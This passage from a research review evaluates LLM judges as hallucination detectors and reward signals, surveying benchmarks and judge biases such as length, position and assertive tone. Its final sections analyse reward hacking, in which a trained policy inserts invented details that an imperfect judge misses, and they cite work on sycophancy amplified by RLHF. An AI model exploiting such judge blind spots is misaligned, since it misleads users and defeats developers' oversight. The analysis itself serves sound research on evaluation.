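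DIAL-SUMMER reports less favourable results. Ramnath and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B summarise 192 conversations between people and an AI assistant, with instructions to be faithful and concise. Two in-house annotators checked each summary for each type of error, and the researchers settled disagreements. At least one hallucination error appeared in 70.3% of the summaries. The rate is high partly because the definition is broad, covering turns in the wrong order, exaggeration, and reasons the summariser made up, such as a remark that the person was probably hungry. Most errors affected a single sentence, and invented material tended to come at the end, where the summariser often added a closing comment.

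Four LLM judges then read the conversations and marked each summary sentence as hallucinated or not. The basic prompt was to look for anything that contradicted the conversation or added to it. The detailed prompt listed the hallucination errors from DIAL-SUMMER. The table shows balanced accuracy, for which 50% is chance.

| Judge | Summaries, basic prompt | Summaries, error list | Sentences, basic prompt | Sentences, error list |
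|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.1% | 67.2% | 58.6% | 60.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.4% | 68.4% | 58.4% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.4% | 61.0% | 60.4% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 60.1% | 63.3% | 56.3% | 56.5% |

The list helped a little in most cases, but it lowered Llama's score on whole summaries. Small differences in these columns mean very little because only about 57 of the 192 summaries contained no hallucination, so correctly passing one more of them raises a judge's balanced accuracy by almost a full point. GPT-5 also did just as well on whole summaries when given a list of errors from an earlier paper instead. The lower scores on sentences suggest that judges sometimes flagged the right summary because of the wrong sentence.

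Ramnath and colleagues also asked about each type of error separately. GPT-5 did fairly well on errors specific to dialogue, with a balanced accuracy of 78.4% for wrong turn order, 70.8% for swapped speakers and 78.0% for claims retold as fact. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well on swapped speakers but scored 56.8% on claims retold as fact. All four judges were close to chance on changes of meaning, such as exaggeration or questions rewritten as statements, with scores between 47.8% and 55.0%. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the judges tolerate such changes more than their annotators did, and they describe their own labels for this category as moderately harsh.

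Strict labels probably explain part of the gap between these scores and the newer results on TofuEval. The summarisers matter too, because the TofuEval summaries come from 2023 models, whose mistakes were probably easier to notice than those of Llama 3.3 70B. Cleaning the TofuEval labels also dealt with ambiguous cases, which judges are most likely to get wrong. The DIAL-SUMMER results don't separate missed errors from false alarms, so we can't tell from them whether judges flag faithful summaries of conversations as often as faithful summaries of news.

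### Replies that must rest on a supplied passage

The usual test for grounded replies comes from FaithDial, a benchmark researchers built in 2022 after finding hallucinations in many conversational datasets. A model receives a passage and the conversation so far, and must write the next reply without adding facts of its own. According to *HALT-RAG* (2025), a paper on hallucination detection, FaithDial also provides training data for classifiers such as FaithCritic, which judge whether a reply is faithful.

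*Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (Ali, Zoabi and colleagues, 2026) includes the instructions given to an LLM judge for this test. The passage or the earlier conversation must support every factual claim in the reply. The reply may paraphrase or make small talk, but it may not add facts from the model's own knowledge, even true ones. If the passage were the two-sentence council item and a user asked when work on the bridge would start, "no date yet" would pass and "probably in spring" would fail.

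Under the rule about earlier turns, the same reply would pass if the user had already said that work would start in spring, because the conversation would then support it. But the rule doesn't distinguish between the user's turns and the model's own, so an unsupported claim the model makes in one turn can count as support in the next.

Ali and colleagues used the test to measure the effect of changing the weights of Dream, a seven-billion-parameter language model. FaithCritic judged 92% of the original model's replies unfaithful, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 93% unfaithful. After the change, FaithCritic's figure fell to 74% and Claude's to 50%, leaving a gap of 24 percentage points. One possible reason for the gap is that Claude's instructions allow small talk and references to earlier turns, which FaithCritic, a classifier, may treat differently. The judges' similar figures for the original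 model are weak evidence of accuracy, because any two judges that flag almost every reply will agree on most of them. Ali and colleagues did not compare either judge with human labels, so their results don't show which was more accurate.

*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) compares a recent judge with people on a related task. A policy assistant for students, built on a three-billion-parameter version of Llama, retrieves passages from policy documents and answers from them. Human raters and GPT-5.4 both scored the answers from 0 to 2 for groundedness (faithfulness to the retrieved passages), and GPT-5.4 saw the same passages as the assistant. The average scores were almost identical, 1.63 from the people and 1.67 from GPT-5.4, but agreement on individual answers was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.40. For correctness, GPT-5.4 gave higher average scores than the people (1.44 against 1.24), and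 kappa was only 0.14.

Two graders can therefore give the same average score while disagreeing about which answers deserve high scores. This may not matter much when reporting the assistant's overall quality, but it matters a great deal in training, because GRPO compares individual answers with each other. However, kappa tends to be low when most scores are near the top of the scale, as they were for groundedness, so the judge may have matched the raters more often than you would expect from a kappa of 0.40. The result also comes from a single run of one small assistant.

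### Open chat with no source

Tests of open chat often use questions that researchers wrote, or errors that they asked a model to make. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) instead uses mistakes from ordinary use. Its benchmark, AuthenHallu, has 800 question–answer pairs, two from each of 400 English conversations. Ren and colleagues selected the conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations between people and LLMs from April to August 2023, after removing unsafe chats, duplicates and requests for stories or code.

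The annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the pairs, or 31.4%. In 157 of these the answer conflicted with facts about the world, in 85 it conflicted with the user's request, and in nine it was inconsistent with itself or the rest of the conversation. Ren and colleagues define hallucination so broadly that the second group can include answers with no false statements. For example, when one user asked how to make amphetamines, the model described the drug instead, and the annotators marked this as a hallucination because it didn't answer the question.

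Three annotators independently labelled the first 200 conversations, with moderate agreement (kappa 0.59). One of them then labelled the other 200. Ren and colleagues also scored one annotator's labels against another's, treating the second set as correct. The average F1 was 73.8%, which gives a rough idea of what a good detector could achieve.

Six open LLMs were tested as detectors, without examples or access to search. The table shows four of them, with counts calculated from the published precision and recall.

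| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Hallucinated answers missed (of 251) | Other answers wrongly flagged (of 549) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 63.3% | 64.5% | 63.9% | 89 | 94 (17%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.9% | 72.1% | 61.7% | 70 | 155 (28%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 45.8% | 50.8% | 136 | 87 (16%) |
| Mistral 7B | 62.0% | 27.9% | 38.5% | 181 | 43 (8%) |

By F1, Llama 3.3 70B barely beats a detector that flags every answer, which would score 47.8%. Letting several models vote did not beat Qwen3-32B alone, which suggests that the models tend to make the same mistakes. Showing the detector the first question and answer before it judged the second slightly improved Qwen3-32B's F1 but lowered the F1 of the other five models.

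Qwen3-32B erred the other way on the RAGTruth news summaries, with few misses and many false alarms. The datasets differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the pattern makes sense because a judge with an article to check against can flag anything it doesn't find there. Without an article, the judge has to recognize on its own that a claim is wrong, and it may let a plausible answer pass.

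AuthenHallu's 31.4% hallucination rate can't serve as an estimate for today's chatbots, because its answers come from 25 models available in 2023, which made mistakes that newer models mostly avoid. One of them failed a simple puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball, for example, and the hallucination rate on maths and number problems was 60%. The age of the answers also affects the detection scores. All six detectors are newer than the models they checked, an advantage that a judge won't have when it grades a policy as capable as itself. But Ren and colleagues tested only open models of up to 70 billion parameters as detectors, and a leading model of late 2026 would probably find more of these errors.

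### Checking cited sources over several turns

A judge that can search for evidence doesn't have to rely on memory. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) built such a judge for long conversations about difficult subjects. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After each of the first two answers, another LLM plays the user and asks a follow-up question, so every conversation has three answers. The model under test has instructions to cite a source for every factual claim.

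For the first three subjects, the judge first extracts claims and their citations. An LLM then writes queries for up to five searches, deciding after each one whether it has enough evidence. The system opens the most promising results, typically up to two web pages and one PDF, and keeps the most relevant passages, about 1,500 words in total. Finally, GPT-5 mini judges whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either answer is no, the claim counts as a hallucination. If the model can't decide, the claim goes to another LLM that can search the web by itself.

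The second verdict requires reading the source. In one example, a model cited a real paper on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and wrote that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". But the paper says that the answers should not change over time. A judge that only looked up the title would have passed the claim.

To test the judge, two postgraduates spent about ten hours checking claims from ten answers about research papers. They agreed on 93.5% of verdicts about whether the source existed and 92.5% of verdicts about whether it supported the claim. The judge matched their consensus on 97.0% of the existence verdicts and 87.9% of the support verdicts. SAFE, an older method that reads only the short snippets a search engine returns, matched the consensus on 94.0% and 81.8%.

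The sample is small, though. The percentages are consistent with a comparison on 99 claims for the second verdict, which would mean the judge was right on 87 and SAFE on 81. They also suggest that Fan and colleagues left out the claims on which the two people disagreed, which are probably the hardest. Nobody tested agreement on the legal and medical questions in this comparison. Still, reading whole documents seems to help with the part of the task where snippets are weakest, but it takes time, which matters more if the verdicts are used as training rewards.

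The best configuration that Fan and colleagues tested was Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, which had an average hallucination rate of 30.2%, compared with 60.0% without search. The averages cover three subjects with citations, where the rate is the share of claims that are hallucinated, and programming, where the judge evaluates each answer as a whole and the rate is the share of answers that are hallucinated. With search, the rate was between 29% and 33% in every subject.

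Ordinary chats would very likely have a lower rate, because Fan and colleagues deliberately chose specialised questions. The judge's instructions are also strict, so a claim fails if the source supports only part of it, and a citation fails if any detail is wrong. The models also date from late 2025. But the gap between 30% and 60% is much too large for the judge's errors to explain easily, unless they depended heavily on whether the model had used search.

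Search reduced invented references more than it reduced misdescribed ones. On research questions, the share of claims from GPT-5.2 (with reasoning) that cited a missing or wrong source fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while the share whose content lacked support fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. The judge also fails a claim on content if its reference is bad, so about 45% of claims made with search cited a real source that did not fully support them. A reward that checked only whether references exist would accept all of those claims.

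Hallucination rates rose in later turns for the three subjects with citations. Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to models building on their own earlier mistakes. On research questions, 4% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later turns, depending on the model. Their judge still counts a repeated error because it checks the cited source. A judge that followed the FaithDial rule and accepted whatever the conversation already contained could miss the error.

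### Conversations judged against written rules

Companies also use LLM judges to check whether a customer-service agent followed its instructions. Breaking a rule differs from making an unsupported claim, but in both cases the judge has to compare each turn of a long conversation with a document. *COMPLIBENCH* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 318 conversations for an airline, a healthcare provider and an insurer. It planted violations by secretly changing some of the simulated agent's rules. On average, a conversation had 16.6 turns, of which 3.7 broke the original rules.

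For each turn, the judge had to name the rule that applied and decide whether the agent had broken it. GPT-5 got both right on about 92% of the compliant turns, and it detected between 78% and 84% of the violations, depending on the industry. The errors add up to roughly one mistake on a compliant turn and almost one missed violation per conversation. GPT-5 judged every turn correctly in only 28% to 47% of conversations. Gemini 3 Pro detected more of the violations, between 91% and 95%.

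Yang and colleagues examined GPT-5's mistakes and concluded that it was too strict with compliant turns and too lenient with violations. In some cases it marked turns as violations for lacking exact wording that the rules didn't require. In others it accepted behaviour that only resembled the right action, such as continuing to help a customer the agent should have transferred to a person. A judge with both faults would penalise a policy for harmless rewording and reward it for behaviour that only looks compliant.

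The evidence for excessive strictness is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Of the 208 mistakes on compliant turns, 119 involved matching the turn to the wrong rule. Some of these did not count against the agent, including one where the judge correctly found no violation but named the wrong rule. The evidence for leniency is stronger, because all 256 mistakes on violations were violations that GPT-5 had passed. However, Yang and colleagues refined the planted violations to be hard to detect and kept those that an LLM judge had missed. As with FaithBench, this selection lowers the judges' scores. The balance of errors also varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made more mistakes on compliant turns than on violations in all three industries.

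Training on the task helped considerably. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 1,400 airline examples, and it found more violations than GPT-5 in all three industries, including the two it wasn't trained on. But the test conversations came from the same generator as the training data, so the model may have learned what planted violations look like.

Nine existing reward models did much worse than the leading LLM judges, with best results of about 60% on compliant turns and 50% on violations. Yang and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on preferences about single replies and never had to follow rules over a long conversation. For the four that return only a number, the test itself may also be part of the problem. It used the sign of the score to decide whether a turn complied, but zero has no particular meaning for a model trained only on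 the gap between two scores. A fairer test would check whether the model scores a compliant reply higher than a violating one.

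## What judges favour when asked which answer is better

A judge that has to name the better answer must decide how much an unsupported claim matters. Summary B of the council item has an invented date, but it also gives the exact vote and a reason for the delay, reads like a news story, and is two words longer than Summary A. A judge that misses the invented date has little reason to choose A. Even if it notices the date, it still has to weigh that error against everything B does better, and it has no guidance on how to do this if it is told only to pick the better summary.

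### Noticing a fault and choosing the answer anyway

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separate these two steps, which they call perception and prioritisation. They collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets and had 21 LLM judges choose the better answer in each pair. In separate calls, the judges also compared the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, assertiveness and hallucination. The judges made each attribute comparison twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time, and the result counted only if the judge named the same answer both times.

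Cao and colleagues then fitted a model that predicts each judge's overall choices from its own attribute comparisons:

$$\Pr(\text{judge prefers the first answer}) = \sigma(b + w_1 d_1 + \dots + w_{87} d_{87})$$

Here d_k is 1 if the judge found more of attribute k in the first answer, −1 if it found more in the second, and 0 if it gave no consistent verdict. The weight w_k reflects how strongly the attribute predicts the judge's choice, b is a constant, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The table shows the average size of some weights across the 21 judges, scaled so that the average attribute scores 1.

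| Attribute | Average size of weight | Pairs with a consistent verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the final answer | 3.94 | 34.9% |
| Hallucination | 2.30 | 30.7% |
| Factual accuracy | 1.15 | 40.1% |
| Interestingness | 0.91 | 58.2% |
| Vividness | 0.75 | 30.8% |
| Assertiveness | 0.64 | 48.7% |
| Specificity | 0.59 | 64.6% |

Hallucination has the fifth-largest of the 87 weights, and it counts against an answer. These judges therefore penalise hallucination when they perceive it, much more heavily than they reward any single feature of style.

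Summary B has several such features, though. Suppose a judge rates B as more interesting, vivid and specific than A, but also more hallucinated. If the first three count in B's favour, their combined weight of 2.25 almost cancels the 2.30 for hallucination. The judge would probably choose A if it also marked B down for factual accuracy, but it would choose B if it didn't detect the hallucination, because nothing else counts against B. This is only an illustration, since the table gives the sizes of the weights without their signs, and attributes such as vividness and interestingness overlap.

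The study also has more direct evidence that a judge can notice a hallucination and still prefer the answer. When two judges chose different winners and both gave a consistent verdict on hallucination, they agreed 89.2% of the time about which answer contained more hallucination. Where they agreed, one judge must have chosen the answer it had itself found to contain more.

We can't infer from this how often judges make that choice in general. Pairs that divide two judges are probably closer than most, and both judges gave a consistent verdict on hallucination in only 13.6% of them. The judges also compared the answers for hallucination in a separate call, so they may not have considered hallucination when giving their overall verdicts.

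### Length and position

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), LLM judges chose the longer summary in about 74% of decided pairs, and the winner was 13 to 14 words longer than the loser on average. Four judges (GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1) compared the summaries in pairs for overall quality. Four open LLMs had written the summaries from 200 science articles that the Guardian published between July and October 2025.

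Longer summaries may cover more of the article, so some of this preference could be reasonable. To reduce the differences in length, Zarei and colleagues set a target for each summary of a tenth of the article's length. A program sent each summary back to the model until its word count was within 10% of the target. The longer summary then won only about 57% of decided pairs. Rewriting can change a summary's content as well as its length, so the drop from 74% to 57% doesn't measure length bias alone.

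Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, came closer to isolating the effect of length. They took two paraphrases of the same summary, padded one with redundant text, and had five open models with seven to nine billion parameters compare them. The padding shifted 4% to 11% of all verdicts towards the longer version, depending on the judge. The judges did favour length that added no information, but the effect was much smaller than one might infer from the 74%.

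A model can lengthen a summary with supported details, so an unfaithful summary doesn't automatically have an advantage here. But a short source such as the council item contains few details. To write more than Summary A, a model has to repeat itself or, like Summary B, add something the source doesn't contain.

The order of the summaries also affected the verdicts. Zarei and colleagues showed each pair of length-controlled summaries in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, they contradicted themselves on 24% to 53% of pairs by choosing the same position both times. They usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second in both orders on 1%. With the article last, it chose the second in both orders on 26% and the first in both orders on 7%.

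When judges contradicted themselves, the two summaries were barely more similar than in other pairs, by two automatic measures. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they can't easily tell which summary is better. If developers randomise the order, this mostly adds noise to the preference data and favours neither faithful nor unfaithful summaries. But many verdicts still contain little information about quality of any kind.

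Letting the judge declare a tie, with no other change, made overall verdicts less consistent between the two answer orders in six of the eight combinations of judge and prompt layout. GPT-5 mini, for example, reversed its preference less often when ties were allowed, but on 26% of pairs it declared a tie in one order and chose a winner in the other.

A combination of changes worked better. The judge first analysed both summaries in writing on four criteria (consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency), then compared them on each, with ties allowed. Zarei and colleagues report that this reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%, relative to judging by criterion without the written analysis or ties. That baseline was itself usually less consistent than a simple overall verdict. Compared with the simple verdict, the combination reduced disagreement in seven of the eight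 settings, but in the other it raised GPT-4o mini's disagreement from 28% to 36%.

The more consistent judge also gives fewer usable preferences. With both changes in place, the same summary won in both orders on only 9% to 29% of the criterion-level comparisons, and the judge declared a tie both times on more than half. A tie may be the right verdict for two similar summaries, but it leaves less data for methods such as DPO, which learn from pairs with a winner.

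The study measured consistency, not faithfulness, and it used no human labels. A judge that always chose the summary with the most invented details, regardless of the order in which the summaries appeared, would get a perfect score.

### An assertive tone

In the council example, "until spring" sounds more certain than "possibly until spring", though the source supports neither. Tapwal and colleagues tested the effect of tone with a "confidence attack". They rewrote one of two equivalent summaries to sound more assertive without changing its facts, then measured how far the verdicts moved towards it.

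When the judge was simply asked to pick the better summary, the assertive version gained between 4 and 11 percentage points. It gained more, between 8 and 14 points, when the prompt told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. Naming accuracy as a criterion is evidently not enough to make a judge ignore tone. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that judges give extra credit for an assertive tone under criteria such as fluency.

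Their third procedure kept the gain to 2 points or less. The judge first wrote notes on each criterion, quoting the article or the summaries as evidence, and could not give a verdict yet. It then scored both summaries from those notes alone, and the scores determined the winner. In the procedure that worked for Zarei and colleagues, the judge also wrote its analysis before making any comparison.

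This procedure produced ties on 82% to 94% of pairs even before any change in tone. A tie is usually correct for paraphrases of one summary, and two people who checked 100 pairs marked 94 and 92 of them as ties. But the test doesn't show whether the judge would choose the faithful summary or still call a tie if the other summary contained an invented date.

The confidence attack compares summaries with the same facts, so it shows that tone can affect which of two equally faithful summaries a judge prefers, but not that it can make a judge prefer a less faithful one. The effect is also modest, the five judges are small models, and Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals.

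### When accuracy is the main difference

Other tests vary the accuracy of the answers. *RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), is a benchmark for reward models and LLM judges. Its factuality part has 475 questions, mostly from real users, each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. Some of the inaccurate answers contain ordinary mistakes, and others come from models told to make subtle errors. A judge passes a question if it ranks the accurate answer first, which would happen 25% of the time by chance.

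The benchmark's top models overall passed 67% to 87% of these questions. Claude Opus 4 scored 82.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 75.5%, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with only eight billion parameters, 84.6%. These are good results because the accurate answer has to beat three others. A policy trained with one of these judges would usually get a higher reward for the accurate answer.

A failure rate of 13% to 33% is still large if the failures follow a pattern that a policy can learn, and the scores don't show whether they do. The test may also be easier than judging answers in practice. Malik and colleagues kept only answers that two LLMs labelled the same way, which probably removed many borderline errors. They also didn't make the inaccurate answers longer or more polished than the accurate one. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the test covers factuality rather than faithfulness.

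A judge should also give lower scores to answers with more errors. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) took 100 questions with known answers and wrote five fluent versions of each answer, ranging from a correct paraphrase to one with most of the important facts wrong. In one series, the date of the US Declaration of Independence changes first, then the year, and by the last version the colonies are escaping Spanish rule.

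Six open LLMs scored each version separately, with the correct answer as a reference. Gharsallah and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the scores followed the number of errors. Tau is −1 if every increase in errors lowers the score and 0 if there is no relationship. It ranged from −0.70 to −0.86 for the judges and from −0.94 to −0.96 for procedures that split the answer into claims and checked each one. Tau was −0.86 when Llama 3.3 70B acted as a judge and −0.94 when it split answers into claims for a separate entailment classifier to check, so the method seems to matter as well as the model.

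These judges had an easier task than a preference judge, because they were given the correct answer and scored only factual correctness. But some of them fairly often ranked the version with more errors at least as high as the one with fewer. Gharsallah and colleagues also describe an earlier study, *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024), in which LLM judges failed to notice that answers had been deliberately made worse in more than half of cases on average. Judges with a reference answer did better in that study than judges that compared two answers. All of these experiments use models from 2025 or earlier, so newer judges may well be more sensitive to errors.

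### Human, extractive and model-written summaries

Another way to look for a preference for fluency is to compare LLM summaries with those of older, extractive systems, which copy sentences from the source. Extractive systems rarely invent anything, though a copied sentence can mislead out of context, for instance if "he" now seems to refer to someone else. Tapwal and colleagues had their five judges compare LLM summaries with those of four extractive systems. In each set of 1,000 comparisons, the judges chose the LLM summary between 970 and 1,000 times.

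The extractive summaries were copied from the source, but that evidently did very little to help them win. The comparison doesn't isolate faithfulness, though, because extractive summaries are often disjointed and may leave out important points, and because nobody checked how many of the LLM summaries contained an unsupported claim. If most were faithful, the judges were right to prefer them. Tapwal and colleagues attribute the result largely to real differences in quality.

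Human-written summaries are a better comparison, because people can write fluently too. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared them with model-written summaries of news stories and how-to articles. They kept only articles with a human summary of 95 to 105 words and asked the models for about 100 words, so length should have had little influence. Eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and GPT-4o mini judged each pair in both orders.

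The judges rarely chose the human summary. All but the smallest judge preferred the model's summary more strongly the fewer words and phrases it shared with the human one. The judges even preferred summaries by the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, although a model that small would probably make more mistakes than a person.

Fang and colleagues call this overlap bias and suggest that LLM judges may respond to a style that different models share. They didn't measure faithfulness, so the model summaries could have been clearer than the human ones, covered different points or added unsupported claims. Many of the human summaries were also originally lists of highlights from news sites, which don't read as smoothly as a continuous paragraph.

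*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, found the opposite preference with much stronger judges. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 each wrote summaries for five datasets, which include very long documents, groups of related documents and European legal texts in 24 languages. The same five models then judged these summaries and a human-written one for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, and ranked them by overall quality. The study excluded each model's judgments of its own summaries.

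The judges ranked the human summary above the model's in 70% to 95% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. All five judges rated the human summaries higher for faithfulness and informativeness. The gaps were smaller for coherence and conciseness, where several models matched or slightly beat the human writers. If fluency had dominated the judges' overall rankings, the models should have done much better.

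Crowd workers also preferred the human summaries, ranking them higher in 66% to 90% of comparisons. They rated them more faithful and informative, but found the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 more coherent. The human summaries also scored higher, by 0.04 to 0.13 on average, on four automatic methods that check claims against outside evidence. The judges therefore preferred the summaries that both the crowd workers and the automatic checks rated as more accurate. A preference for length can't explain the result, because the human summaries were shorter relative to their sources.

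This is the strongest evidence here against the idea that judges generally reward fluency over faithfulness. It comes from leading 2026 models, while most of the evidence for that idea comes from small or older ones. But it doesn't show how these judges would treat Summary B, because human summaries differ from model summaries in many ways. The human summaries could have won mainly because they were more informative, with faithfulness making little difference.

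The prompts may matter as much as the models. Fang and colleagues asked only for the name of the best summary, while Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues asked for a separate faithfulness score alongside the ranking. A judge that has given a summary a low faithfulness score may be less likely to rank it first. The two studies also used different documents and human writers, so their results don't show how much of the reversal comes from better judges and how much from a better prompt. A useful test would give small and large judges the same summaries, with both prompts.

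### What human raters reward

Some of these preferences probably came from people. Developers originally collected preference data from human raters, and they still train many reward models on it. Zarei and colleagues note that a 2020 study of summarisation found that human raters saw longer summaries as better.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had models write answers in more and less assertive styles, and found that crowd workers were less likely to notice factual errors in the more assertive ones. Overall preference scores also gave too little weight to factuality. A reward model trained on such preferences could learn to favour assertive answers.

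The datasets that Cao and colleagues collected show what more recent preference labels favour. About two-thirds of the answer pairs have labels from human raters, and the rest from AI systems or benchmarks. For each attribute, Cao and colleagues calculated how often the labelled winner was the answer in which a judge had found more of that attribute. A figure of 50% would mean no relationship between the attribute and the label.

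| Answer with more of this attribute | Share of pairs in which it was the labelled winner |
|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 73.7% |
| Assertiveness | 64.9% |
| Admitted limitations | 58.5% |
| Hedging | 54.3% |
| Hallucination | 44.9% |

These percentages describe the labels, not the judges' own choices. The labels favour accuracy strongly and assertiveness quite strongly, but the answer with more hallucination still won 44.9% of the time. One possible reason is that detailed answers contain more claims for a judge to doubt but also please the people choosing between them. The hallucination figure also relies on the judge's perception, which may be wrong, and each percentage ignores every other difference between the two answers.

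Assertive answers and hedged answers can both win more than half the time because each figure covers a different set of pairs, and a long answer may contain both firm statements and caveats. If anything, raters slightly favoured answers that admit uncertainty, so the table is not evidence that they penalise such answers.

According to Tapwal and colleagues, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found that LLM judges penalised expressions of uncertainty while human raters did not. A judge with this bias would mark down "the delay may last until spring" but accept "until spring", although the first makes a weaker claim about something the council never decided. The bias may be small in most comparisons, since Cao and colleagues tested 21 judges and found that hedging influenced their choices only about half as much as an average attribute did.

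## When an unsupported claim raises the reward

AI judges lower the score for hallucinations they detect, but they also reward the detail and vividness that an invented claim can add. Training will push a policy towards adding an invented claim such as "until spring" if doing so raises its reward on average. That depends on how often the judge detects the claim, how much it deducts when it does, and how much the claim adds to the score when it doesn't.

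### The break-even detection rate

Suppose a policy can write the same summary with or without an invented date. If the judge misses the date, the summary scores g points more than the plain version. If the judge notices it, the summary scores c points less. When the judge notices with probability p, the average change in reward is (1 − p)g − pc, which is positive when

$$p < \frac{g}{g+c}$$

Suppose an invented date adds 0.5 points to the reward when the judge misses it and subtracts 2 points when the judge detects it. Inventing the date then raises the average reward if the judge detects fewer than 20% of such dates (0.5/2.5). It raises the reward by 0.25 points on average at a 10% detection rate and lowers it by the same amount at 30%. Increasing the penalty to 4.5 points would reduce the threshold to 10%, but would have no effect on claims the judge never detects.

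By this test, many of the judges in earlier sections look safe. GPT-4o flagged 86% of the hallucinated news summaries in RAGTruth, far above the 20% threshold. But c is a net penalty, the penalty for the invented detail minus whatever the judge rewards about it. In the illustration based on the weights from Cao and colleagues, Summary B's attractive features added 2.25 and its hallucination subtracted 2.30. If we treat those weights as rewards, B gains 2.25 when the judge misses the hallucination and loses only 0.05 when the judge detects it. The threshold is then about 98%, which almost no judge would meet.

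False alarms raise the threshold too. Suppose the judge wrongly flags the plain summary with probability f, and any flag deducts the same c points. Inventing the date raises the expected score when p is below (g + fc)/(g + c). GPT-4o flagged about 25% of the faithful news summaries. At that rate, the threshold in the first example rises from 20% to 40%, because a summary that leaves the date out can also lose points. The threshold stays above f however large the penalty is, so a heavy penalty discourages invention only if the judge flags summaries with invented claims more often than faithful ones.

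Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, derive the same threshold for a model that chooses between honesty and a deception that might be detected. In their theory, the choice depends on the model's possibly mistaken belief about the risk of detection. Reinforcement learning doesn't need such a belief, because it adjusts the policy using the rewards its answers actually receive. Xu and colleagues also argue that a model can settle into hallucinating even when the reward model prefers true answers. That result depends on the strong assumption that the learner treats fluency and truth as opposite ends of a single scale.

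### How optimisation magnifies a small advantage

A claim that adds very little to the reward can still become common. When training maximises reward minus a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible policy has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here π₀(y) is the original probability of answer y, r(y) is its average reward, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

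Suppose 10% of a policy's answers to a prompt contain an unsupported claim, and the judge scores these answers 0.3 higher than the rest. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies their odds by e³, or about 20, from 1:9 to about 20:9. The share of unsupported answers therefore rises from 10% to about 69%. With a much stronger penalty, β = 1, it would rise only to 13%.

The formula assumes that training can set the probability of every answer to every prompt independently, and that it continues until no further improvement is possible. Real training may not reach this ideal. The same weights produce all the answers, so a change made for one prompt affects others, and training stops after a limited number of steps. With the coefficient of 0.001 that Chen and colleagues used, the formula implies that an advantage of 0.01 would multiply the odds by about 22,000. This comparison is rough because GRPO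 rescales its rewards, but it suggests that the length of training often limits the drift more than the penalty does. The policy also has to produce an unsupported answer before training can reinforce it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this formula, with β inverted, to study why models agree with users' false beliefs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy on a reward model learned from human preferences. For each question where the user was mistaken, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

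They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer more likely to endorse the user's mistake on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely on the others. The same reward model can therefore make a policy more accurate on most questions and less accurate on a large minority. Agreeing with a user's mistake is only one kind of factual error, and the selection experiment involved no training.

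### Why random errors do less harm than systematic ones

The threshold for a judge's detection rate assumes that every invented claim has the same chance of detection. For the earlier judge that detects 30% of invented details, with g = 0.5 and c = 2, each invented detail lowers the reward by 0.25 on average if the misses are random. With β = 0.1, the formula then predicts that the share of unsupported answers falls from 10% to about 1%.

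Now suppose that 30% of the unsupported answers contain a wrong number, which the judge always notices, and the other 70% contain an invented reason, which it always misses. Its overall detection rate is still 30%, but answers with invented reasons now reliably earn an extra 0.5 points, and the share of unsupported answers rises from 10% to about 92%. A developer needs to know the detection rate for each kind of claim, because a judge with a good average can still miss one kind nearly every time.

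Experiments with right and wrong answers show a similar difference. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write short Python programs, with test results as the reward. They reversed every test result in a random share of the answer groups. With 20% of groups reversed, the average score in late evaluations was within one percentage point of the 0.890 reached with correct rewards, although the confidence interval includes a loss of nearly three points.

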